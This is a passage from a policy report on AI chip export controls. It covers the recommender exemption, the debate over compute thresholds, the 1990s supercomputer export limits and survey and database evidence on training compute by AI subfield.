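Above the limit, purpose does matter, because the seller needs no license under the new data center control if the data center gives restricted companies computing power only for "commercial recommender systems". The definition quoted by Holland & Knight covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for sorting or recommending commercial goods, services or content. The suggestions must be based on users' behavior, their past transactions or the attributes of the items. Katten note that the exemption excludes any system that generates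 new text, images, audio, video or software. A system that chooses which shoes an online shop shows a customer qualifies, unless it also writes the shoes' descriptions.

Some recommenders use a language model to summarize posts before ranking them. The definition leaves unclear whether these systems are exempt, because the summaries are new text but no user sees them. Katten points out that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict the exemption by giving data centers that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a license, and advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

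To use the exemption, the supplier must file a report with BIS that identifies the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier performed. The report does not show what the chips are computing, and the supplier might not operate the data center. An inspector would need records from the operator that show, for example, which programs ran, on how many chips and with what data. The word "exclusively" makes the inspector's task easier, since a single training run for a chatbot would establish a violation.

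Physical measurements might also help. A traditional recommender stores huge tables with a row of numbers for each user and product, and spends much of its time looking up rows in memory. Training a language model keeps the arithmetic circuits busy for weeks, with regular bursts of data between chips. An operator could see the difference in power use and network traffic. But the two kinds of system are becoming more alike. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta built recommenders that treat a user's actions as a sequence and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next token. Such a system would be harder to distinguish from a chatbot using these measurements.

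Occasional misuse could be valuable because the exemption appears to have no upper limit. Suppose a social media company rents 10,000 H100s for recommendations and secretly uses them to train language models for four hours each night, when fewer people are online. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the chips would complete about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 nights, more than twice what a cluster at the 12-million limit could do running around the clock over the same period. Companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run very large recommender systems and also develop language models, so they would have the chips and a reason to use them this way.

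BIS justified the exemption by saying that recommenders are less of a threat, but it makes more sense as an attempt to spare ordinary commerce. BIS's reason is plausible for weapons design or cyberattacks. It is less convincing for "weaponized disinformation", which the agency lists among its concerns, because recommenders determine which posts people see. When the US government defended its 2024 law forcing a sale of TikTok, it argued partly that China could covertly manipulate what the app shows Americans.

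Older rules target harmful uses. In earlier guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that an exporter may need a license if it knows that a rented data center will be used to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This requirement applies regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold, so in principle it covers even the eight-chip server. But it depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer training a weapons model has a strong incentive to misdescribe the work.

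### The dispute over training-compute thresholds

The Diffusion Rule's figure of 10²⁶ operations came from domestic regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than that many operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

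Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She maintains that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older models many times their size, so the same amount of training compute produces different capabilities in different years. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it compute longer before it answers, and neither adds to its training compute. Training compute is also hard to define. If a developer trains a small model on text that a large one wrote, a regulator has to decide whether to count the large model's compute. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that are adjusted as the field changes, and combine compute with other measures of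 risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend a narrower use. They argue that compute is the best available first filter for general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it. Tests of what a model can do are more informative, but developers can't run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and say it should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Heim and Christoph Winter, similarly treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for each other.

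Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a mistake would do. Hooker's examples show that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years, but not that it fails for models that similar developers train in the same year, and a first filter needs to do little more than rank those. If the filter only requires a developer to file a report and run some tests, a false alarm does little harm. Missing a dangerous small model is serious whatever the filter requires. Hooker's argument is stronger on this point, particularly since developers began selling models that reason at length before answering, because much of what those models can do depends on compute used after training.

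False alarms do more harm under export licensing, because a refusal means a lost sale or a customer without computing power. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights went further than the filter that Heim and Koessler defend, because it required a license once training crossed 10²⁶ operations, without testing what the model could do. But it exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, so its scope would change as open-weight models improved, which is the kind of adjustment Hooker wants.

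The November 2026 rule is closer to a filter, because BIS reviews each application above the limit individually. It also avoids having to count training compute, since the limit of 12 million TPP covers all the chips that restricted companies use, whether for training, inference or experiments. Its weakness is that the limit is fixed, while improving methods mean that 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model each year. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only for general-purpose models, so their case doesn't support using one to find a dangerous protein model or a drone's target recognizer.

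## Supercomputer controls in the 1990s

The closest precedent for the chip rules is the American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government set a performance threshold and paid researchers to compare it with the weapons and military tasks that needed such machines. In the first comparison, a Stanford University study called *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to derive the right threshold from evidence.

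Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. This became unworkable once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department dropped the requirement for the first models. The United States and Japan had agreed a year earlier to coordinate their controls on the fastest machines. For seven years they used a list of about ten named computers. Manufacturers complained that the decisions looked arbitrary, and the two governments replaced the list with a numerical performance threshold.

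### Composite theoretical performance

The controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. CoCom, which coordinated Western governments' export controls during the Cold War, adopted the measure in June 1990. CTP was calculated from the hardware alone. It combined the speeds of a computer's processing units and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

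In June 1991 the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer as any machine of 195 Mtops or more. Within two years some desktop workstations exceeded that figure. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's machines now counted as supercomputers. His administration proposed 2,000 Mtops, and after talks with Japan the Commerce Department set the limit at 1,500 in February 1994.

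In 1996, the government made a larger change by sorting countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which included Russia and China, civilian buyers needed a license only above 7,000 Mtops, while military buyers faced a lower limit. By January 2002, further increases had raised the third-tier limit to 190,000 Mtops, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure.

### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and his co-authors began with three premises: some important military problems are impossible or nearly impossible to solve without a powerful computer, hostile countries have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems, and governments can keep the computers away from those countries. If any of the three is false, the control is either pointless or unenforceable.

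The first and third premises can be quantified as a floor and a ceiling for the control threshold. The floor is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can buy on the open market or build itself despite the controls. The ceiling is set by the least demanding military application that needs more than the floor, because a higher threshold would leave the computer for that application uncontrolled. If every application of concern can run on a computer below the floor, no threshold would be effective.

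To find the floor, the study looked at what made a machine hard to track: small size, a low entry price, large numbers sold, sales through dealers, an active second-hand market and easy upgrades. Silicon Graphics had sold several thousand servers of a type that cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. A customer could buy the small version, switch it off, insert more processor boards and restart it without telling anyone. The study judged that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after launch, which put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. The floor was expected to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

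Russia, China and India had all built parallel computers, increasingly from Western processors, but by 1995 these were slower than the workstations and servers that anyone could buy. They therefore did not raise the lowest performance level at which export controls could work. The controls had helped prompt India's program. Its weather bureau acquired an American Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it, and Indian engineers responded by designing their own machines.

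### What the applications needed

For the ceiling, the authors drew on a Defense Department database of about 700 applications and interviewed the engineers behind a small fraction of them. They asked each engineer for the least powerful computer that could do the job, then looked up its rating in Mtops. The engineers found the question odd because they were used to asking for faster machines, and the authors acknowledged that some answers were subjective. The study took about three months.

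| Application | Computer in use or planned (Mtops) | Estimated minimum (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Design of the F-22 fighter | 958 | Probably 189 |
| Design of a candidate for the next strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Shipboard infrared sensor against cruise missiles | About 13,000 | About 7,400 |
| Seabed modeling for sonar in shallow water | Up to 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
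| Military weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | Just over 10,000 |
| Radar templates for automatic target recognition | 24,000 or more | 20,000 |

The two uses that had justified the controls during the Cold War, nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, no longer did so. American scientists had designed the first nuclear weapons with mechanical calculators, and a personal computer was more than enough to repeat the work. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 Mtops, which was already below the floor, and they also needed data from nuclear tests, which no computer could supply. Codebreaking by trying every possible key can be split among many small machines, so it did not justify any threshold either.

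More than two-thirds of the applications with usable data could run below the floor. Among the rest, Goodman and colleagues found a group of research projects that started at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of military operations that started at about 10,000. A threshold could therefore still have an effect only within a narrow range. The 1996 limit of 7,000 Mtops was at the bottom of the research group.

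The list also exposed weaknesses in using one number for every task. Engineers used a computer rated at 2,000 to 4,600 Mtops to develop a new kind of sensor for finding submarines, but expected the finished sensor to need only about 500. A country that obtained the design could therefore use it on hardware far below the limit. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American military's communications network ran mostly on workstations rated at 21 and 53 Mtops. The network had performed badly in late 1990 but was working well by the ground attack in February, entirely because of software changes.

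Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They still found many military applications, but few that were extremely important, likely to be pursued effectively by a hostile country, and severely held back without a computer that governments could actually withhold. The government relied on the study for much of the basis for further changes in 1999.

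### The auditors' objections

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, reviewed the 1996 decision in 1998. Its report, *Export Controls*, said the government had relied on a Stanford study with significant limitations. GAO found too little evidence for the study's claims that the computers were available worldwide and that governments lacked the resources to control them. It also objected that the study had not assessed how countries of concern could use the computers for military ends. Meanwhile, the number of export licenses for these computers had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had taken over the screening of buyers from the government.

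The study gives some support to the complaint about availability. In it, Cray and Silicon Graphics said they still knew where nearly all of their machines were, but they could not know how many processors a customer had since added. That is a good reason to doubt a limit on performance, but it is far from proof that hostile countries already had the machines.

GAO's other, more fundamental objection was that the figures in the table describe American programs, with American engineers, test data and deadlines. Another country could accept a two-week run for a calculation the US Navy wanted overnight, and a country without the materials for a stealth aircraft would gain little from a computer powerful enough to design one. GAO noted in another 1998 report that, apart from nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified how particular countries might use these computers or at what performance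 levels. The second premise, about the abilities of hostile countries, was therefore largely untested, even though the threshold depended on it as much as on the other two.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The CTP measure rated single machines, but engineers were learning to connect ordinary workstations with standard network cables and free software and run them as one computer. None of the parts in such a cluster could be controlled, and there was no approved way to calculate the cluster's CTP.

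The combined rating of a cluster's machines was a poor guide to its performance, which depended on the task. In one test, 16 IBM workstations rated at roughly 40 Mtops each, or about 640 in total, ran a weather model at a quarter of the speed of one Cray processor rated at 500. The parts of a weather model must constantly exchange results, and the network connecting the workstations was too slow. A cluster could match a supercomputer at codebreaking or analyzing many separate images, because these tasks involve little exchange. A limit on CTP was therefore too strict for some clusters and too lax for others, depending on what the owner wanted to compute.

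Goodman and his co-authors left clusters out when they set their floor because they considered a cluster less widely useful than a single machine with the same rating. This was reasonable in 1995, but within a decade Chinese clusters built from commodity parts had entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers.

### Adjusted peak performance

By then CTP was also inaccurate for single machines. Makers of ordinary processors had added circuits for video and sound that worked on short numbers, and these circuits raised the CTP score. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimates that this overstated some systems' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also understated the performance of vector supercomputers, specialized machines that apply one instruction to a long row of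 numbers and that the agency considered far more important for national security. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate the score, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), took effect in April 2006, after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom, had agreed to it. For each processor, the exporter takes the peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic and multiplies it by a weight:

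APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the processor's rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector machines came closer to their theoretical peak on the tasks that mattered. Officials set the new limit at 0.75, which a non-vector machine reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion.

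The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) tells exporters to rate a cluster joined by a standard network, such as Ethernet, by its fastest node alone. In the guide's examples, which use a common AMD processor, 1,024 processors joined by a proprietary network in a Cray XT3 have an APP of about 1.6, more than twice the limit. The same 1,024 cores in four-core servers on an Ethernet network have an APP of 0.006, and adding servers does not change it. Officials had accepted that they could not stop anyone from building such clusters, so they confined the control to special-order machines that only a few companies could make.

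### Comparison with AI chips

Total processing performance again counts short-number arithmetic, which APP excluded. Officials designed APP when their main concern was physical simulation. They considered short-number arithmetic a distortion, and a chip with no 64-bit circuits has an APP of zero. Their main concern with the present measure is AI, which mostly uses short numbers, so the measure takes whichever number format gives the highest score.

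The rule for clusters has also reversed. The 2006 guide did not require adding up a cluster's nodes if they were connected by a standard network such as InfiniBand, which now connects the servers in many AI data centers. Under that method, a data center with 50,000 AI chips would count as one server. Under the November 2026 limit on data centers abroad, the chips that serve restricted companies are added up, even across linked sites.

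Chip supply is more concentrated now than in the 1990s, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. In 1995 nearly all the important microprocessors already came from American firms or their foreign licensees. Controls failed anyway because the processors went into thousands of cheap machines that many companies sold through dealers. A server with eight AI chips has some of the same features, since it is small, costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and passes through resellers. By the tests of 1995, such a server is close to uncontrollable, while a data center with tens of thousands of chips is not. Governments today can also apply controls earlier in the supply chain, at the few factories able to make the chips. That option mattered little when ordinary processors were good enough.

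The other big difference is how the applications' computing needs change over time. The computing needed to design the F-117A could only fall as methods improved, so once the floor had risen past that amount, the control could never restrict that work again. The training compute of leading AI models has kept growing, so it has stayed ahead of what a buyer can easily gather below the limits. The nearest equivalent in the 1990s was military weather forecasting. An eight-processor Cray was barely adequate for forecasts at 45 km resolution, and the Navy and Air Force already wanted a machine of more than 100,000 Mtops to reach 5 km. A control on computers could keep a rival's forecasts worse than America's for as long as finer forecasts required faster machines.

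Controls meant to preserve a lead in the best AI models resemble the weather case, while controls meant to block a particular capability are closer to the F-117A case, because a model good enough to be dangerous stays dangerous when better ones appear, and later developers can reach the same level with less compute. To block a capability, officials need to know the minimum compute it requires and how quickly that minimum is falling. The chip rules list automatic target recognition and cyberattacks among their concerns but give no such figures for them. GAO found much the same gap in 1998.

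## How much compute each AI subfield uses

In 1995, the Stanford researchers could ask weapons engineers for the least powerful computer that would do each job. The closest equivalents for AI are a 2022 survey of what American researchers felt they lacked and public records of how much compute developers used to train several thousand models. Neither gives a minimum, because a developer with plenty of chips has little reason to find out how few would have been enough.

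### A survey of AI researchers

CSET, the Georgetown policy center, surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people from industry found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 percent of the list. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

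Respondents could name more than one field. Computer vision was named by 151 respondents, language by 143, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) by 80, and robotics by 72, while 160 chose "other". Robotics and reinforcement learning were more common among academics, and language was more common among respondents from industry.

Respondents mainly answered questions about the project they considered their most significant contribution of the previous five years. Ninety percent said specialized knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the project's success, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute and 51 percent of unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and only about a fifth would buy compute first.

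Still, 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute. But 43 percent had never rejected a project for that reason, and respondents gave up projects more often because they lacked data or researchers. Some had planned their work around the hardware they had, and one wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Some of the respondents who were content with their compute had therefore already ruled out work that needed more of it.

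Respondents whose largest projects had used more compute, however, worried more about having enough in future, and CSET adds that heavy users more often made extra compute their top budget priority. The survey measured use in GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one chip. So few people chose the two highest answers, 50,001 to 500,000 hours and more than 500,000, that Gelles and colleagues merged them. On Nvidia's A100, running at 40 percent of its peak, 50,000 hours amounts to about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. A data center at the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP could do about a hundred times as much in 90 days, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most respondents were therefore working far below the scale at which that limit applies.

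There is less evidence on individual subfields. An online appendix compares the subfields within each field. Gelles and colleagues list language modelers among the groups with unusual needs or preferences, along with heavy users, employees of AI startups and academics who rely entirely on cloud computing, but they draw no strong conclusions about these groups because the numbers are small. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public repository, contains the questionnaire and the number of respondents in each subfield. Ethics rules kept CSET from releasing individual answers, so outsiders cannot test the comparisons.

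### From the survey to export controls

CSET concluded that restricting other countries' access to compute may constrain some kinds of AI research more than others. Micah Musser, lead author of its survey report, argued in *The Hill* that policy should respond to the whole field and "not just to a few important but anomalous language models".

CSET's conclusion goes well beyond the data. The respondents were Americans who could buy any chip they could afford, and they described the shortages they met under those conditions. Someone who needs two chips for a month will not list compute as a problem, but would if there were no chips to buy. The conclusion still holds because the controls leave some chips available. Gaming cards and chips below the 2023 tiers need no license under the chip entry, and a project of that size can run on them.

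The survey's age is a bigger problem. Of the respondents, 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the previous decade, more than for any other factor. Only 40 percent expected the same of the next decade, while the share who strongly credited better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 percent. Since the survey, the largest known training run has grown about 200-fold. Algorithms have improved too, so this growth doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but many researchers in vision and robotics now build on large models that did not exist at the time.

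Respondents also estimated their own compute use in hours, with an hour on an old gaming card counted the same as an hour on an A100. Gelles and colleagues suspect that this hides a gap between academia and industry, which reported similar hours but very different spending. They surveyed people who do AI research and leave open how access to compute affects people who apply it. An army that copies a published method can skip most of the failed experiments behind it, so it may need less compute than a researcher.

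### Training runs on record

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the largest public database of AI models. According to its *AI scaling*, the database's 24 November 2026 edition covers more than 3,700 models. Some developers publish their training compute. When they don't, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, Epoch AI works it out from the model's size and data, the chips and training time, the cost, or, as a last resort, benchmark scores.

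The table lists some of the largest known models in seven subfields alongside more typical ones. The time column shows how long a data center at the 12 million TPP limit would take to repeat each model's final training run, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Subfield | Model | Date | Training FLOP | Time at the limit | Above 2.3 × 10²⁴? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 53 years | Yes |
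| | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years | Yes |
| | Median notable model | Jan. 2021 to June 2022 | About 3.5 × 10²² | 32 hours | No |
| Image and video | Cosmos-Predict1, adapted for robots | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 54 days | No |
| | Parti | June 2022 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 20 days | No |
| | Median notable image generator | Jan. 2021 to June 2022 | 1.5 × 10²² | 14 hours | No |
| Vision | ViT-22B | February 2023 | About 4 × 10²³ | 15 days | No |
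| | Median notable model | Jan. 2021 to June 2022 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 3 hours | No |
| Proteins and genomes | Evo 2 | February 2025 | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 85 days | Too close to call |
| | ESM3 | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 41 days | No |
| | Median notable model | Jan. 2021 to June 2022 | 5 × 10²¹ | 5 hours | No |
| Games | AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4 days | No |
| | Median notable model | 2013 to 2021 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 19 minutes | No |
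| Robotics | PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 days | Yes |
| | GR00T-N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 22 days | No |
| | Median manipulation model | 2023 to mid-2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 2.4 days | No |
| Weather | GraphCast | December 2022 | At most 2.1 × 10²² | 19 hours | No |
| | FourCastNet | February 2022 | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 19 minutes | No |

Most of the figures, and the entries behind the medians, come from Epoch AI's list of notable models and its robotic manipulation page. ESM3's developers published their own total. The figures for ViT-22B and Evo 2 come from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a patch of an image or a letter of DNA. GraphCast's figure is what its 32 Google chips could have done in four weeks at full speed.

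Only language models clearly exceed 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from their own training. PaLM-SayCan exceeds it because Epoch AI counts the training of PaLM, the Google language model inside it. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute in California, is almost exactly at that figure, and this kind of estimate isn't precise enough to tell whether it is above or below.

The largest models in each subfield differ much more in training compute than the median models do. The language model Grok 4 took at least 20,000 times as much compute as the weather model GraphCast. But the medians for language, image generation, biology and vision models from the 18 months before the survey are within a factor of about ten of one another. Compute varies far more than that within a subfield. The largest language model from those 18 months took almost a million times as much as the smallest. Game-playing systems vary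 widely too. In 2019 Facebook's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP of training, which one H100 could do in under three minutes. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank in the video game *StarCraft II* that same year, took more than a million times as much.

A major result can also require little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. A server with eight H100s could repeat its final training run in 11 days.

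Much of the difference in compute use between subfields comes from how much usable data each one has. Training a larger model is worthwhile only if there is enough data to train it on. Language models can draw on trillions of words from the internet. Weather models have only the records of Earth's atmosphere, and GraphCast trained on 39 years of them. Robotics has no comparable source, because someone usually has to record each demonstration of a robot folding a shirt or opening a drawer. Epoch AI notes that robots still lack generality and dexterity, but that a lack of compute doesn't seem to be the reason.

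In the 1990s, weather forecasting was the clearest example of a military task that always needed a faster computer. The AI model GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It still depends indirectly on supercomputers, because a European forecasting center made the model's training data by combining old observations with a physical simulation. But the center publishes those data, so a country does not need to repeat the simulation to train such a model.

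The survey and the records both indicate that few projects are very large. Gelles and colleagues concluded that a shortage of compute mainly affects a small minority of researchers. Of the more than 40 language models with compute estimates in Epoch AI's records for January 2021 to June 2022, only two exceeded 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP: PaLM and Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematics and science. No model from the other subfields did. This agreement is more convincing because Epoch AI's list favors large models, while the survey included anyone who had published in a leading venue.

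### Growth by subfield

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold per year for notable models since 2010 and about 5-fold per year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the latter. Comparing an early model with a later, much larger one gives rough rates for the other subfields.

| Subfield | From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
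| Language | GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 4.2-fold |
| Image generation | First GAN, June 2014 | Parti, June 2022 | 5.6-fold |
| Vision | AlexNet, September 2012 | Noisy Student, November 2019 | 4.6-fold |
| Vision | Noisy Student, November 2019 | ViT-22B, February 2023 | 2.3-fold |
| Proteins and genomes | ESM1b, December 2020 | Evo 2, February 2025 | 4.3-fold |
| Games | DQN, December 2013 | AlphaStar, October 2019 | 20-fold |
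| Robotic manipulation | Trend line, January 2018 | Trend line, August 2025 | 4.5-fold |
| Weather | MetNet, March 2020 | GraphCast, December 2022 | More than 10-fold |

These rates depend heavily on the choice of models. If the biology comparison starts with ProtBERT-BFD, a larger protein model published five months after ESM1b, growth falls to 2.9-fold. The fastest rates come from subfields that started with very little compute, and those rates may not last. Compute for game playing grew 20-fold a year until AlphaStar, but no later game-playing model on Epoch AI's list had used more by mid-2022. Growth in vision also slowed.

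Compute use in robotics and biology has grown about as fast as in language, but from a much lower base. At 4.4-fold a year, compute grows a hundredfold in about three years, so a subfield that uses 1 percent as much as language is roughly three years behind. PaLM was the first language model to pass 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in April 2022. In biology, Evo 2 reached about the same level almost three years later, and Epoch AI's trend line for robotic manipulation reached it in August 2025. The trend line is a loose guide, since its margin of error is about a factor of five and the largest manipulation models of 2025 fell below the line. But if growth continues, a fixed limit that now affects only language models will start to affect the largest projects in other subfields.

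### What the records leave out

These totals leave out experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, and for 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Research and development as a whole therefore took about four to ten times as much compute as the final runs. If the same ratio held in biology, the work behind ESM3 would have taken between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the yardstick. But all three companies build language models, and there is no comparable estimate for a protein laboratory. A laboratory could also spread its experiments over several smaller sites without needing a data center above the limit.

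Training compute is an even worse guide to inference compute. Facebook's recommender system DLRM took about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, which a data center at the limit could do in 13 seconds. Yet Udit Gupta and colleagues at Facebook reported in 2020 that recommenders accounted for more than 79 percent of the AI inference in the company's data centers. Recommendation was one of the largest users of compute in AI, even though it appears to be one of the smallest when only training is counted. Language models have also shifted toward inference as companies sell models that work on a task for hours. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running such agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

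Small models are missing for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, cost more than a million dollars to train (or more than 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost, if that is higher), has more than a million monthly users, was the best at its task when it appeared, or has similar historical importance. In the latest edition, Epoch AI marks 1,128 of 3,731 models as notable. An object detector that a company trains for a warehouse camera, or that an army trains for a drone, is unlikely to meet any of these criteria.

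When a model comes in several sizes, the database also tends to list the one that took the most compute. YOLOX, a family of object detectors from the Chinese company Megvii, appears in the list of notable models as YOLOX-X, at 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The smallest member of the family, YOLOX-Nano, has about 1 percent as many parameters and can run on a phone. Anyone who used the list to estimate how much compute object detection needs would get a figure that is far too high.

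Gaps among the largest models are harder to judge. Epoch AI says its coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse in specialized subfields, so it may have missed large models there. Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI has not published the training compute of its video generator Sora, and Google has not published Veo's. Either model could have used more compute than the video entry in the table. In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Given how fast the training compute of language models had been growing, the true record was probably higher by then.

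The estimates can be far off. Epoch AI labels each one as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. It has cut its figure for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in an older version of its data called *Compute-intensive models*, to 3.5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4's 90 percent interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, so even the low end is above the yardstick. Errors of this size matter little when comparing Grok 4 with GraphCast, but they are large enough to change whether Evo 2 or PaLM-SayCan falls above the yardstick. The figures for several commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are inferred from benchmark scores. They can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

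### General models in other subfields

Language has not always been the subfield that uses the most compute. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser write in *AI and Compute* (2022) that the largest models in the early years of deep learning classified images. After those systems passed human performance on some tasks, researchers turned to other problems, where compute use kept rising. In Epoch AI's records, the model that used the most compute was an image classifier in May 2018, the game-playing system AlphaStar in October 2019, and the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. An export rule written in 2018 to target the most compute-intensive subfield would therefore have targeted image classification.

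Vision has since become compute-intensive again, this time through general models. GPT-4 and the models that followed it accept images as well as text, so Epoch AI lists them under both vision and language. A company that wants to find cracks in a bridge can train a small detector or send its photographs to a general model that took a thousand times as much compute to train. Both are computer vision, so no single figure now describes how much compute the subfield needs.

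Before 2022, the robot manipulation model that used the most compute in Epoch AI's data was OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, at 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That record rose almost 3,000-fold, to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when Google researchers connected the language model PaLM to a mobile robot. PaLM rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction such as cleaning up a spilled drink, a second model estimated whether the robot could carry out that skill from where it stood, and the robot chose its actions by combining the two scores. Nearly all of the recorded compute came from PaLM's earlier training, and the robotics team's own share was too small to change the figure.

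As of mid-2025, no later manipulation model in Epoch AI's data had exceeded that total. Developers have mostly switched to smaller language models that can respond fast enough to control a robot. Epoch AI says the largest manipulation models typically use about 1 percent of the compute of frontier models in other domains, and the gap had widened by mid-2025. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, a model for humanoid robots, used less than 0.2 percent of the compute that Grok 3 had used a few months earlier. One explanation, from the personal newsletter ameliakmichael, is that small models that handle both images and text already understand commands and recognize objects well enough, so a better frontier model does not usually make a better robot.

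Robotics could use more compute if developers gather enough data to make larger models worthwhile. *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) combined results from 198 papers and found that robot models improve with more data, parameters and compute, much as language models do. Biology now uses large amounts of compute. ESM3 and Evo 2 use similar methods to language models, but their developers trained them from scratch on proteins and DNA.

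For now, extra compute does not reliably make a better robot. In June 2025, Meta researchers compared two models for planning a robot arm's movements by predicting what its camera would see next. One was Cosmos-Predict1, Nvidia's large video model, which the researchers had adapted with recordings of robots. The other was their own V-JEPA 2-AC, which took about one-sixtieth as much compute to train. The smaller model was better overall at grasping and moving objects, and it planned each action in 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for Cosmos.

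## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Epoch AI's records list the compute developers used at the time. Later developers usually need less compute to reach the same result because methods and training data improve, so a capability that only the largest projects can achieve today may be within reach of a small buyer in a few years. How soon that happens determines how long a fixed limit, such as the 12 million TPP of the November 2026 rule, can keep the capability from the companies it restricts. For language models, the main estimates of the fall in required compute range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

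### Measuring efficiency

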